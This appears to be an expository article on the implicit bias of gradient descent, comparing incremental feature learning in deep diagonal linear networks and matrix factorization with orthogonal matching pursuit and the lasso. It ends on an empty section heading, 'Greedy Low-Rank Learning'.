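# Does gradient descent in deep networks select features greedily? Depth, sparsity and the comparison with orthogonal matching pursuit

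## Sparse regression, greedy selection and diagonal linear networks

Gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, repeatedly changes the weights by a small amount in the direction that lowers the error fastest. Deep networks that start from small weights often learn in stages, using a few features of the data early and others much later or not at all. *The Implicit Bias of Depth* (Gissin, Shalev-Shwartz and Daniely, 2019) compared this behaviour with orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP), an older algorithm that builds a model by adding one feature at a time, and found that the two chose similar features. Later theory connected the simplest such networks to another kind of method, which keeps the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients small. Both methods come from linear regression with too many features.

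### More features than examples

A linear model predicts a number $y$ from an input $x$ as a weighted sum, $\beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_d x_d$. Each coordinate $x_i$ is a feature, and $\beta_i$ is its coefficient. With $n$ training examples, the inputs form a matrix $X$ with $n$ rows and $d$ columns, the targets form a vector $y$, and fitting the data exactly means solving $X\beta = y$. If $d$ is larger than $n$ and a solution exists, there are infinitely many. For a single training example with input (2, 1) and target 2, the coefficients (1, 0), (0, 2) and (0.8, 0.4) all fit exactly, as does every other point on the line $2\beta_1 + \beta_2 = 2$. The data alone do not determine which solution to choose.

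People often want a sparse solution, meaning one with few nonzero coefficients. In *A First Course in Sparse Optimization*, Lu (2026) gives the example of finding the genetic markers that matter for a disease. A model that spread small coefficients over thousands of markers would not help much there, even if it predicted well. Lu argues more generally that many real signals can each be described accurately with a few components, once someone has found the right ones. A sparse model also has a better chance of predicting new data when such a description exists, but insisting on sparsity can do harm when it doesn't.

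In signal processing, the same problem is described as writing a signal $y$ as a combination of a few atoms, which are the columns of $X$ and together form a dictionary. Finding the best combination of $k$ atoms by brute force means trying every subset of that size, and there are about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ ways to choose 10 atoms from 1,000. *Greed is Good* (Tropp, 2004) points out that the problem is NP-hard when the dictionary is unrestricted. No fast general algorithm is known for NP-hard problems, so practical methods replace the exact search with something easier.

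### Orthogonal matching pursuit

OMP replaces the search over subsets with a series of local choices. It is "greedy" in the computer science sense because it takes the option that looks best at each step and does not undo that choice later. Pati, Rezaiifar and Krishnaprasad named the algorithm in *Orthogonal Matching Pursuit* (1993), though Tropp traces the idea to a 1989 paper by Chen, Billings and Luo. With all features scaled to length 1, the algorithm runs as follows.

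1. Set every coefficient to zero. The residual, the part of the target that the model does not yet fit, is then the whole target.
2. Compute each feature's residual correlation $u_i = X_i^\top (y - X\beta)$, the inner product of the feature with the residual.
3. Add the feature with the largest $|u_i|$ to the support, the set of features in use.
4. Refit the coefficients of all features in the support by least squares, and update the residual.
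5. Return to step 2, unless the residual is small enough or the support has reached the size wanted.

OMP differs from its predecessor, matching pursuit, in the refit in step 4. Matching pursuit changes only the coefficient of the feature it has just selected. Refitting makes the residual orthogonal to every feature in the support, so their correlations with the residual are zero and OMP never selects the same feature twice. Pati and colleagues showed that with $M$ features, OMP reaches the best possible fit in at most $M$ steps, while matching pursuit may approach that fit without ever reaching it.

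Suppose the features are the three standard basis vectors and the target is (3, −2, 1). The initial residual correlations are 3, −2 and 1. OMP selects feature 1 and gives it the coefficient 3, which cuts the squared error from 14 to 5. The residual is now (0, −2, 1), so OMP selects feature 2 next, with coefficient −2, and the error falls to 1. Selecting feature 3 reduces the error to 0. Because the features are orthogonal, refitting never changes an earlier coefficient, and the first $k$ features selected are the best possible $k$. This optimality holds for any orthonormal dictionary, as Tropp notes, but it can fail when the features are not orthogonal.

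OMP also differs from forward stepwise selection, a greedy method from statistics, when features overlap. Forward stepwise selection tries each unused feature, refits the whole model with it, and keeps the feature that leaves the smallest squared error. Signal-processing papers call this orthogonal least squares. *Joint k-step analysis of Orthogonal Matching Pursuit and Orthogonal Least Squares* (Soussen, Gribonval and colleagues, 2011) lists several other names for it, including "order recursive matching pursuit" and "optimized orthogonal matching pursuit", which helps explain why people confuse it with OMP.

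OMP and forward stepwise selection can choose different features. Suppose feature A is (1, 0, 0), B is (0.8, 0.6, 0) and C is (0, 0, 1), and the target is (10, 2, 1.5). The initial residual correlations are 10 for A, 9.2 for B and 1.5 for C, so both methods begin with A and give it the coefficient 10. This leaves the residual (0, 2, 1.5), whose correlation is 1.2 with B and 1.5 with C, so OMP adds C. Forward stepwise selection adds B because it chooses the feature that gives the smallest squared error after refitting. Adding B reduces that error from 6.25 to 2.25, while adding C reduces it only to 4.

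The gap arises because most of B lies along A. OMP compares all of B with the residual, including the part that duplicates A and can contribute nothing. Forward stepwise selection removes that part and rescales the rest to length 1 before comparing. As Soussen and colleagues explain, the two rules always agree on the first feature when all features have the same length, and they rarely differ by much when features are nearly orthogonal. OMP needs less computation because it solves one least-squares problem per step, while a direct implementation of forward stepwise selection solves one for every unused feature. OMP is also sensitive to scale, since doubling a feature's length doubles its correlation with the residual. The same change doesn't affect forward stepwise selection.

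This distinction matters for the comparison with networks because Gissin and colleagues describe OMP as choosing the feature "which most improves the current model". That is true of OMP if it tests each feature by adjusting only that feature's coefficient, which reduces the squared error by exactly $u_i^2$. If the other coefficients can also adjust, the description fits forward stepwise selection.

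### The L1 alternative

A different way round the search over subsets is to change what counts as simple. The L1 norm of a coefficient vector is the sum of absolute values, $\|\beta\|_1 = \sum_i |\beta_i|$. Unlike the number of nonzero coefficients, it is a convex function, and standard optimization methods can minimize it efficiently. Tibshirani (1996), in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*, proposed minimizing the squared error subject to a limit on this norm. The lasso has an equivalent form with a penalty:

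$$\min_\beta \; \tfrac{1}{2}\|y - X\beta\|_2^2 + \lambda \|\beta\|_1 .$$

This penalty produces coefficients that are exactly zero. Moving a coefficient slightly away from zero lowers the error term at a rate $|u_i|$ and raises the penalty at a rate $\lambda$, so the move lowers the objective only if the size of the residual correlation, $|u_i|$, is larger than $\lambda$. A penalty on squared coefficients has no slope at zero, so it does not keep coefficients at exactly zero.

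When $\lambda$ exceeds every initial residual correlation, all coefficients are zero. As $\lambda$ falls, features enter the model, and the solutions form the lasso path. If the features can fit the data exactly, the path ends at an exact fit with the smallest L1 norm. In signal processing, this minimization problem is called basis pursuit.

In the orthogonal example with target (3, −2, 1), the lasso moves each coefficient towards zero by $\lambda$ and stops at zero. As $\lambda$ decreases, feature 1 enters at $\lambda = 3$, feature 2 at $\lambda = 2$ and feature 3 at $\lambda = 1$. OMP selects the features in the same order but gives them different coefficients. When feature 3 is about to enter, the lasso solution is (2, −1, 0), while OMP with two features has (3, −2, 0).

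Efron, Hastie and colleagues (2004), in *Least Angle Regression*, gave an efficient way to follow the lasso path. Least angle regression (LARS) begins, like OMP, with the feature most correlated with the target, but it raises that feature's coefficient only until another feature is equally correlated with the residual. It then moves both coefficients so that the two correlations fall together, until a third feature's correlation equals theirs, and so on. To follow the lasso path exactly, LARS must also remove a feature from the support if its coefficient reaches zero. Efron and colleagues ran both versions on data from 442 diabetes patients with ten variables each. LARS took 10 steps, and the lasso took 12 because one variable dropped out near the end and came back a step later.

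With the overlapping features A, B and C from before, LARS raises A's coefficient from zero. When it reaches 4, A and B both have a residual correlation of 6, so B enters second. C enters only once the common level has fallen to 1.5. OMP instead gives A its full coefficient of 10 before choosing again, which removes most of B's correlation with the residual. OMP and the lasso choose different second features purely because they raise A's coefficient by different amounts before the second choice.

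Greedy and L1 methods differ in practice in how they add and remove features. OMP fits its current features as well as it can before adding another, and it never removes one. The lasso shrinks its coefficients, brings in new features gradually, and can drop a feature that has become redundant. Every point on the lasso path solves a single optimization problem, whereas an OMP support is only the result of a sequence of choices, each reasonable when it was made.

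Neither approach is better in general. Efron and colleagues call forward selection "overly greedy", and in their simulations with 64 predictors its accuracy fell more abruptly than that of LARS as features were added. At their best, though, the two were close: forward selection explained 95.0% of the true signal after 3 steps, and LARS explained 96.3% after 10. *Extended Comparisons of Best Subset Selection, Forward Stepwise Selection, and the Lasso* (2017) found that forward stepwise selection performed about as well as a full search for the best subset, and that the full search often did worse than the lasso except when the signal was strong relative to the noise.

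On easy problems, OMP and basis pursuit may select the same features. Tropp defines the coherence $\mu$ of a dictionary as the largest absolute inner product between two different atoms, and proves that if some combination of fewer than $\tfrac{1}{2}(1/\mu + 1)$ atoms fits the signal exactly, both methods recover it. With $\mu = 0.1$, the guarantee covers supports of up to five atoms. In the example with A, B and C, where $\mu = 0.8$, it covers supports of only one atom. An algorithm that picks the same features as OMP on a dictionary with little overlap may therefore be following an L1 rule instead.

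### Gradient descent and implicit bias

Write $\theta$ for the weights of a model and $L(\theta)$ for its loss, the error on the training data. Gradient descent repeats the update $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$, where $\eta$ is the step size. Letting the step size shrink to zero turns the sequence of updates into a smooth curve,

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\nabla L(\theta),$$

which theorists call gradient flow. Most of the exact results about feature selection in networks concern gradient flow, because calculus applies to it directly.

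Neither procedure explicitly involves sparsity or any norm. When many solutions fit equally well, the training method and starting point determine which one training reaches. This is called implicit bias. In ordinary linear regression, every gradient is a combination of the training inputs, so coefficients that start at zero stay within the space those inputs span. In the example with input (2, 1) and target 2, the coefficients can only be multiples of (2, 1), and the only multiple that fits is (0.8, 0.4). This is the exact fit with the smallest L2 norm, or Euclidean length, and it uses both features. The review *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) states that from any other starting point, gradient descent ends at the exact fit nearest to where it began. Plain linear regression therefore has no tendency towards sparsity.

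### The diagonal linear network

The diagonal linear network is the simplest model in which depth changes this outcome. Each layer multiplies each input coordinate by its own weight, without mixing coordinates or applying a nonlinear function, and the last step adds up the results. The prediction is still $\sum_i \beta_i x_i$, but each coefficient $\beta_i$ is now a product of $N$ trainable weights, where $N$ is the depth.

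Versions differ in how they arrange the weights. In the basic model of Gissin and colleagues all layers share one positive weight per feature, so $\beta_i = w_i^N$, which rules out negative coefficients. For their comparison with OMP they used a form that allows both signs:

$$\beta_i = w_{+,i}^N - w_{-,i}^N .$$

*Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives every layer a separate weight, so each coefficient is the product $a_{i,1} a_{i,2} \cdots a_{i,N}$.

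Depth adds no expressive power here. To obtain any positive coefficient in the two-sign form, set $w_{+,i}$ to its $N$th root and $w_{-,i}$ to zero, and do the reverse for a negative one. A depth-5 network can represent exactly the same predictions as plain linear regression, and its lowest possible training loss is the same. What differs is the path that training takes. For the shared-weight version with loss $\tfrac{1}{2}\|y - X\beta\|_2^2$, the chain rule gives

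$$\frac{d\beta_i}{dt} = N^2\, \beta_i^{\,2 - 2/N}\, u_i .$$

At depth 1 the factor in front of $u_i$ is 1, so a coefficient moves at a speed equal to its residual correlation. At depth 2 the factor is $4\beta_i$, so a coefficient of 0.1 grows a thousand times faster than one of 0.0001 with the same residual correlation. Small coefficients therefore stay small for a long time and then rise quickly. A coefficient at exactly zero would never move, so training has to start from small nonzero weights.

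The consequences appear even in the example with input (2, 1) and target 2, when both coefficients of a depth-2 network start at a small value $\varepsilon$. Feature 1 always has twice the residual correlation of feature 2, so the logarithm of its coefficient grows twice as fast, and therefore $\beta_2 = \sqrt{\varepsilon \beta_1}$ throughout training. With $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, the network ends near (0.995, 0.010). As $\varepsilon$ goes to zero, the endpoint approaches (1, 0), the exact fit with the smallest L1 norm. Linear regression started from zero gave (0.8, 0.4) on the same data with the same loss.

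The starting value $\varepsilon$ is an initialization scale, a term papers use for either the size of the weights or the size of the coefficients they produce. The two can differ greatly, since at depth 5 weights of about 0.16 produce a coefficient of 0.0001. In the two-sign form, the two powers cancel, so the coefficient starts at exactly zero and the scale refers to each power separately. The scale affects the solution as well as the speed of training. According to the 2022 review, the bias of a diagonal network shifts from the L1 norm towards the L2 norm as the scale grows.

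When the initialization scale is small, one feature grows almost to its fitted value before the next has visibly moved, which resembles OMP's alternation between selecting and refitting. The endpoint, however, suggests an L1 method. Zhao and colleagues prove that with infinitesimal initialization these networks end at a solution that minimizes a version of the L1 norm. *Diagonal Linear Networks and the Lasso Regularization Path* (Berthier, 2025) shows that for depth 2 the running average of the coefficients follows the lasso path, exactly under one condition on the path and approximately otherwise. But OMP and the lasso can disagree as early as the second feature. The question is whether a network brings in the feature with the largest residual correlation at that moment, as OMP does, or responds to something else, such as the correlation each feature has accumulated since training began,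 and whether either rule still holds in networks with nonlinear layers.

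## The case for greedy selection: deep linear models learn features one at a time

The argument that depth makes gradient descent greedy is easiest to follow when the features do not interact. Gissin and colleagues set up and solved a model with this property, and worked out how small the initial weights must be for it to learn features one at a time. The required size changes sharply between depth 2 and depth 3.

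### The coefficient equation

The model is a diagonal linear network in which each feature has one positive weight shared across all $N$ layers, so $\beta_i = w_i^N$. A vector $\beta^*$ of nonnegative target coefficients generates the labels. Every coefficient starts at the same small value $\beta_0$, so every weight starts at $\beta_0^{1/N}$.

Two assumptions make the model easy. The features are uncorrelated Gaussian variables of equal variance, and the loss is the population loss, the average error over all possible inputs instead of over a training set. The squared error then reduces to the squared distance between the coefficients and their targets:

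$$\ell = \frac{1}{2N^2}\, \mathbb{E}_x\big[(\langle \beta^*, x\rangle - \langle \beta, x\rangle)^2\big] = \frac{1}{2N^2} \sum_i (\beta_i - \beta_i^*)^2 .$$

Dividing by $N^2$ only rescales time, so that models of different depths train on similar time scales. The residual correlation of feature $i$ is now simply $\beta_i^* - \beta_i$, whatever the other coefficients are doing. Gradient flow moves each weight according to

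$$\frac{dw_i}{dt} = \frac{1}{N}\, w_i^{N-1} (\beta_i^* - \beta_i).$$

The coefficient changes $N w_i^{N-1}$ times as fast as the weight. Multiplying the two gives the earlier growth equation, now without the factor $N^2$ and with the residual correlation written out:

$$\frac{d\beta_i}{dt} = w_i^{2N-2}(\beta_i^* - \beta_i) = \beta_i^{\,2-2/N} (\beta_i^* - \beta_i).$$

The power $w_i^{N-1}$ affects the coefficient's speed twice, through the gradient with respect to the weight and through the weight's effect on the coefficient. The coefficient is a product of $N$ equal factors, so when the factors are small, changing one of them hardly changes the product. The gradient is therefore small, and the small change it causes in the weight barely changes the coefficient. For a coefficient of 0.0001 with a target of 1, the speed is about 1 at depth 1, 0.0001 at depth 2 and 0.0000046 at depth 3.

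The features separate because growth compounds. Slowness alone would not separate them, since at the start it holds them all back equally. Dividing the equation by $\beta_i$ gives the relative growth rate, $\beta_i^{\,1-2/N}(\beta_i^* - \beta_i)$. At depth 2, this is close to $\beta_i^*$ while the coefficient is small, so each coefficient grows exponentially at a rate equal to its target. From depth 3 on, the relative rate also rises with the coefficient, so any lead widens even faster.

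At depth 1 the factor disappears and the solution is

$$\beta_i(t) = \beta_i^* - (\beta_i^* - \beta_0)\, e^{-t} .$$

Every coefficient covers the same fraction of its remaining distance in the same time, so no feature comes first. At depth 2 the solution is an S-shaped curve:

$$\beta_i(t) = \frac{\beta_0\, \beta_i^*\, e^{\beta_i^* t}}{\beta_i^* + \beta_0 \,(e^{\beta_i^* t} - 1)} .$$

The coefficient stays near zero for roughly $\ln(\beta_i^*/\beta_0)/\beta_i^*$, rises quickly, and levels off at its target. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) had already derived this curve, up to a rescaling of time, in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, for linear networks with two full weight matrices and uncorrelated inputs. They concluded that the time needed to learn an input-output relationship is inversely proportional to its strength. For depth 3 and above, Gissin and colleagues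 could solve the equation only implicitly, with time as a function of the coefficient.

A feature whose target is zero never rises above its starting value, since its residual correlation is never positive. If only a few targets are nonzero, only a few coefficients become large.

Gissin and colleagues plotted the curves for targets of 12, 6, 4 and 3. With an initial coefficient of 0.0001, all four coefficients reach half their targets at about time 0.69 at depth 1. At depth 2, they do so at about 0.97, 1.83, 2.65 and 3.44 respectively. When the largest coefficient reaches 90% of its target at depth 2, the second is at only 1.7% of its own, so the model clearly learns the first feature before the second. The last two are less well separated. When the coefficient with target 4 reaches 90%, the one with target 3 is already at 33%. At depth 3, with the same initial coefficient, that 33% falls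 to about 0.2%.

### Incremental learning and the depth theorem

With any nonzero starting value, all the useful coefficients grow at the same time, though at very different speeds, so Gissin and colleagues needed a definition of incremental learning that allows some overlap. Take two coefficients with targets $\beta_i^* > \beta_j^* > 0$, both starting at $\beta_0 < \beta_j^*$, and choose fractions $s < 1/4$ and $f$ between $3/4$ and 1. Learning is $(s,f)$-incremental if the larger coefficient reaches the fraction $f$ of its target no later than the smaller one reaches the fraction $s$ of its own. With $s = 0.1$ and $f = 0.9$, the larger coefficient must be 90% learned before the smaller one is more than 10% learned.

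Their main theorem concerns the largest $\beta_0$ that permits this, written $\beta_0^{\text{th}}$. The proof compares two escape times. Rearranging the coefficient equation gives the time a coefficient needs to grow from $\beta_0$ to a fraction $\alpha$ of its target:

$$t_\alpha(\beta^*) = \int_{\beta_0}^{\alpha \beta^*} \frac{d\beta}{\beta^{\,2-2/N}(\beta^* - \beta)} .$$

Learning is incremental exactly when $t_f(\beta_i^*) \le t_s(\beta_j^*)$. Let $r = \beta_i^*/\beta_j^*$ be the ratio of the targets. Both coefficients have to cross the range from $\beta_0$ to $s\beta_j^*$, and the larger one crosses it at least $r$ times as fast. In the time this saves, it must climb the rest of the way to $f\beta_i^*$. Replacing the factor $(\beta^* - \beta)$ by suitable constants turns this into a sufficient condition:

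$$\frac{1}{1-f}\int_{s\beta_j^*}^{f\beta_i^*} \frac{d\beta}{\beta^{\,2-2/N}} \;\le\; (r-1) \int_{\beta_0}^{s\beta_j^*} \frac{d\beta}{\beta^{\,2-2/N}} .$$

The left side covers the remaining climb and does not depend on $\beta_0$, while the right side measures the time saved and grows as $\beta_0$ shrinks. At depth 2 the integrand is $1/\beta$, so the right side grows only like the logarithm of $1/\beta_0$, and $\beta_0$ has to be tiny to make it large enough. At depth 3 and above, the right side grows like a power of $1/\beta_0$, so a moderately small $\beta_0$ is enough.

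For depth 2, this condition and a matching necessary one give

$$s\beta_j^* \left(\frac{s}{rf}\right)^{\frac{1}{(1-f)(r-1)}} \le \beta_0^{\text{th}} \le s\beta_j^* \left(\frac{s}{rf}\right)^{\frac{1-s}{r-1}} \qquad (N=2),$$

and for greater depths the sufficient condition gives, with $q = (1-f)(r-1)$,

$$\beta_0^{\text{th}} \ge s\beta_j^* \left(\frac{q}{1+q}\right)^{N/(N-2)} \qquad (N \ge 3).$$

As the two targets approach each other, $r - 1$ goes to zero, and the depth-2 threshold shrinks exponentially in $1/(r-1)$. At depth 3 the threshold shrinks no faster than $(r-1)^3$, and at depth 4 no faster than $(r-1)^2$. The theorem also gives an upper bound for $N \ge 3$, but the last step of its proof drops a term that the inequality needs. The comparison between depths does not rely on that bound, because depth 2 fails above its own upper bound and greater depths work at least up to their lower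 bound.

### How small the weights have to be

With $s = 0.1$, $f = 0.9$, a ratio of 1.1 and the smaller target equal to 1, the upper bound for depth 2 is $0.1 \times (0.1/0.99)^9$, or about $1.1 \times 10^{-10}$. For depth 3, the lower bound is $0.1 \times (0.01/1.01)^3$, or about $9.7 \times 10^{-8}$. A depth-3 model can therefore start from a coefficient almost 900 times larger than any that works at depth 2.

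The difference is greater for the weights, which are what people set when they train a network. A depth-2 weight is the square root of its coefficient, so it can be at most about 0.00001. A depth-3 weight is the cube root of its coefficient, so about 0.005 is small enough.

These bounds understate the gap. Solving $t_f(\beta_i^*) = t_s(\beta_j^*)$ directly gives the thresholds themselves, shown below with the bounds for the same case.

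| Depth | Bound on initial coefficient | Weight at that bound | Actual threshold, coefficient | Actual threshold, weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.00001 | 3.5 × 10⁻²¹ | 6 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 3 | at least 9.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.005 | 9 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.045 |
| 4 | at least 9.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.056 | 7 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.16 |

Depth 2 does badly here because the two targets are so close. If one target is twice the other, the depth-2 threshold rises to a coefficient of about 0.0007, or a weight of about 0.026, which is easy to arrange. But with many useful features, some pairs of targets will probably be close, and the closest pair determines how small the initial weights must be for all the features to be learned one at a time.

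The waiting period remains in deeper models. At each depth's threshold, the larger coefficient takes about 45 units of normalized time to reach 90% of its target at depth 2 and about 60 at depth 3, and it spends roughly nine tenths of that time below 10% of its target. A 10% larger target makes a coefficient grow only about 10% faster, so the waiting period has to be long for the time saved to cover the whole climb. Depth changes how small the initial weights must be to produce a wait of that length.

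Later work found similar effects of depth without assuming uncorrelated features. Zhao and colleagues showed that in a depth-3 diagonal network, the time before a new feature emerges grows in proportion to $1/\text{scale}$, where scale is the scale of the initial weights. The time then spent fitting the feature does not depend on the scale. Li, Hegde and colleagues (2021), in *Implicit Sparse Regularization*, studied noisy data with correlated features, where gradient descent has to stop early to give a sparse model. They found that more depth widens the range of initialization scales that work and lengthens the period in which stopping gives a good result. *The Accuracy Well* (2026) still describes Gissin and colleagues as showing that with more depth, the initialization doesn't need to be as small.

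### Finite steps and classification

The theorem assumes gradient flow, but for depth 2, Gissin and colleagues also proved a version for ordinary gradient descent with a step size of at most $c/\beta_1^*$, where $\beta_1^*$ is the largest target and $c$ is below about 0.83. The bounds have a similar form, but two quantities that depend on the step size replace the ratio $r$ in the exponents. Both approach $r$ as $c$ goes to zero, so for small steps the dependence on the ratio is still exponential.

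The guarantee is less general than the permitted range of $c$ suggests. If the largest target is 1.1 times another target, the lower bound on the threshold is meaningful only when $c$ is below about 0.075. With larger steps, the theorem does not guarantee that any starting value is small enough.

Gissin and colleagues gave only an informal argument about finite steps for deeper models, because their proof relies on an explicit solution. *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks* (Bartolomaeus and Rauhut, 2026) proves that gradient descent converges at any depth if the steps are small enough, and also treats the stochastic version. It describes the solution that training reaches in terms of a weighted L1 norm, but does not give the order in which features appear.

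The slowing factor also appears in classification. Suppose the labels $y_j$ are $+1$ or $-1$ and the loss on an example is $e^{-y_j \langle \beta, x_j\rangle}$, which is large when the model puts the example on the wrong side. With $m$ training examples, gradient flow gives

$$\frac{d\beta_i}{dt} = \frac{N^2}{m}\, \beta_i^{\,2-2/N} \sum_{j=1}^{m} y_j\, x_{j,i}\, e^{-y_j \langle \beta, x_j\rangle} .$$

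The sum replaces the residual correlation and gives more weight to examples the model classifies badly. Gissin and colleagues expected features to enter one by one until those in use could separate the two classes. After that, increasing the existing coefficients lowers the loss and shrinks all the gradients, so the coefficients of unused features should stay small. They presented this as intuition and tested it experimentally.

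The experiment used 200 random examples with 100 features each, labelled by a weight vector with only 4 nonzero entries. A sparse classifier could therefore separate the data, but the max-margin classifier, which keeps the nearest examples as far from the boundary as possible, was not sparse. Over 100 runs, depth-1 models ended close to the max-margin solution, while deeper models ended close to the sparse vector, especially when the initialization scale was small. The largest coefficients in the deeper models rose one after another.

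Gissin and colleagues then repeated the test with linear convolutional networks. Each layer multiplies every frequency component of the input by its own weight, so the network is diagonal in the frequency domain. The labels depended on 4 frequencies. Unlike in the solvable model, the layers did not share weights and started from random Gaussian values. The frequencies still emerged one by one in the deeper networks, and the learned solutions were close to the sparse one, so shared weights and identical starting values are less likely to explain the effect. They also derived the coefficient equation for the singular values of certain matrix models and of a simple quadratic network.

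### From one feature at a time to matching pursuit

As the initial coefficients shrink towards zero, the learning phases separate completely. Training then amounts to repeatedly adding a feature and optimizing over all the features in use. Gissin and colleagues pointed out that OMP does the same, and proposed treating incremental learning as a continuous-time version of a greedy algorithm. Their experiment comparing the two on random dictionaries supported this view.

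They also saw a practical advantage in the network. OMP has to solve or approximate a fitting problem every time it adds a feature, and they saw no immediate, efficient way to extend it to classification or to learning low-rank matrices. Gradient descent needs only a differentiable loss. On this view, a deep model can select features greedily in settings where no efficient greedy algorithm is known.

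The solvable model supports only part of this analogy. Because its features are uncorrelated, refitting changes nothing, and OMP, forward stepwise selection and the lasso would all select features in the same order as the network, from the largest target to the smallest. The depth theorem is good evidence that deep models learn features one at a time, but it gives no reason to prefer OMP's rule over the lasso's as a description of how they select features.

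Later theory supports the refitting half of the analogy for features that do interact. *Incremental Learning in Diagonal Linear Networks* proved that for depth 2, as the initialization scale goes to zero, coordinates become active one after another while the model minimizes the loss over the active ones. The proof required negatively correlated features and more data than parameters. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks* (2023) showed, with only minimal assumptions on the data, that depth-2 training jumps between saddles, points where the gradient is zero but the loss can still fall. Each saddle minimizes the loss under a constraint on which coefficients are nonzero. Zhao and colleagues extended the result to deeper networks. Unlike in OMP, a coefficient already in use cannot change sign during the refit.

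The first selection also matches OMP's, even when features are correlated. While every coefficient is tiny, the predictions are close to zero, so the residual correlations hardly change. Zhao and colleagues describe the time a feature needs to emerge as a distance divided by a speed, where the distance depends on the feature's initial weights and the speed is the size of its correlation with the target. If all features start from the same weights, and those weights favour neither sign, the distances are equal and the feature with the largest absolute correlation emerges first. OMP picks the same feature.

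For the later selections, the closest link to OMP comes from a modified training procedure. In *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit*, Kumar and Haupt (2025) proposed building a network one neuron at a time. Each new neuron starts with very small weights, chosen to match the current residual as well as possible, and gradient descent then retrains the whole network. In a depth-2 diagonal network, each neuron corresponds to one feature, and they showed that the procedure selects the same features as OMP if every round of retraining reaches the global minimum. They proved this condition for the first round and assumed it for the rest.

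They illustrated this with the features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.1, 1.067) and the target (1, 2). Both OMP and their procedure select feature 3 and then feature 1, ending at the coefficients (1.19, 0, 1.88). As the initialization scale goes to zero, the solution found by ordinary depth-2 training instead approaches (1, 2, 0), the exact fit with the smallest L1 norm. The example depends on feature 3 being slightly longer than the other two. If all three have length 1, OMP selects feature 2 and then feature 1, and also reaches (1, 2, 0).

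Neuron Pursuit selects each new feature only by its correlation with the current residual, because it initializes each new neuron from scratch. Ordinary training never resets the unused weights, so a feature that was strongly correlated with the residual in an earlier phase keeps its growth from that phase and can emerge before the feature OMP would select next.

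## Greedy learning of rank in matrix factorization

The strongest theorem supporting the greedy account is for a model whose weights form full matrices. As in a diagonal network, training never resets this model's unused weights. But they can rotate towards whatever the model has not yet fitted, whereas each weight in a diagonal network is always tied to one feature.

### Rank as a form of sparsity

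Matrix sensing is the problem of recovering an unknown $d \times d$ matrix $M^*$ from measurements $y_i = \langle A_i, M^* \rangle$. Each measurement is the inner product of $M^*$ with a known sensing matrix $A_i$, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. Matrix completion is the special case in which each measurement reveals one entry of $M^*$. *Efficient Compression of Overparameterized Deep Models through Low-Dimensional Learning Dynamics* (Kwon, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) credits the Netflix prize, a contest to predict missing film ratings, with starting the extensive research on matrix completion. When there are fewer measurements than entries, many matrices usually fit the data.

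In matrix factorization, the estimate is a product of trainable matrices, $W = W_N \cdots W_1$. If every factor is $d \times d$, the product can be any $d \times d$ matrix, so any bias toward simple matrices has to come from training.

Simple here means low rank. The singular value decomposition writes any matrix as

$$W = \sum_r \sigma_r\, u_r v_r^\top ,$$

where the $u_r$ are orthogonal unit vectors, the $v_r$ are too, and the singular values $\sigma_r$ are not negative. The rank is the number of nonzero singular values. Rank-one matrices $u_r v_r^\top$ therefore take the place of features, singular values take the place of coefficients, and the rank is the sparsity level. The counterpart of the L1 norm is the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values. Gissin and colleagues used this correspondence to carry their solvable model over to deep matrix sensing, where the bias towards sparse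 solutions becomes a bias towards low rank.

The correspondence is limited because a dictionary in sparse regression is a fixed list, whereas rank-one matrices form a continuum. The model therefore has to find the directions $u_r$ and $v_r$ of each component as well as its size.

### From the nuclear norm to rank

*Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization* (Gunasekar et al., 2017) conjectured that gradient flow on $W = UU^\top$, started from infinitesimal weights, ends at the exact fit with the smallest nuclear norm. The paper proved this for sensing matrices that commute ($A_i A_j = A_j A_i$ for every pair). If the conjecture held in general, gradient flow would pick the exact fit whose singular values have the smallest L1 norm.

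Other work studied the path of training. Saxe and colleagues had shown that a two-layer linear network first learns the strongest input-output relationships, those with the largest singular values. In *Implicit Regularization of Discrete Gradient Dynamics in Linear Neural Networks*, Gidel, Bach and Lacoste-Julien (2019) extended this result to correlated inputs. They assumed that the input covariance nearly commutes with a matrix built from the input-output covariance, and that the initial weights align with the singular vectors of the input-output covariance. As the initial weights shrink to zero and time is rescaled to match, component $i$, with singular value $\sigma_i$, appears abruptly at time $1/\sigma_i$. Between jumps, the network stays at the best fit of its current rank. They also proved a version for gradient descent with small steps. A one-layer linear model, by contrast, learned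 the components simultaneously.

Arora and colleagues then examined depth in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* (2019). If the factors start balanced, so that adjacent layers have matching sizes, each singular value of the product obeys

$$\frac{d\sigma_r}{dt} = N\, \sigma_r^{\,2-2/N}\, \langle u_r v_r^\top, -\nabla \ell(W) \rangle ,$$

where $\ell$ is the loss as a function of $W$. This is the coefficient equation again, up to a constant, with the residual correlation of a rank-one matrix on the right. Their deeper models leaned more strongly towards low rank, and as Kwon and colleagues describe the result, needed fewer measurements to recover the target.

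In *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, Razin and Cohen (2020) considered a 2 × 2 matrix whose off-diagonal entries are both 1, whose lower-right entry is 0 and whose upper-left entry is missing. Every exact fit has determinant −1. But if the factors start balanced and their product has positive determinant, gradient flow keeps the determinant positive. The loss can then approach zero only if the missing entry grows without bound. As it does, every norm of the matrix also grows without bound, while the matrix gets closer to rank one. The exact fit with the smallest nuclear norm has a 0 in the missing position, so training keeps moving away from it.

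In many cases where gradient descent recovers a low-rank matrix, the result doesn't show whether rank or the nuclear norm describes training better. *Implicit Balancing and Regularization* (2023) proves that gradient descent from small random weights finds the low-rank target when the measurements satisfy a restricted isometry property, meaning they nearly preserve the size of every low-rank matrix. Minimizing the nuclear norm recovers the same target when a strong enough version of this property holds. For a similar reason, OMP and basis pursuit agree on dictionaries whose elements overlap little.

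### Greedy Low-Rank Learning

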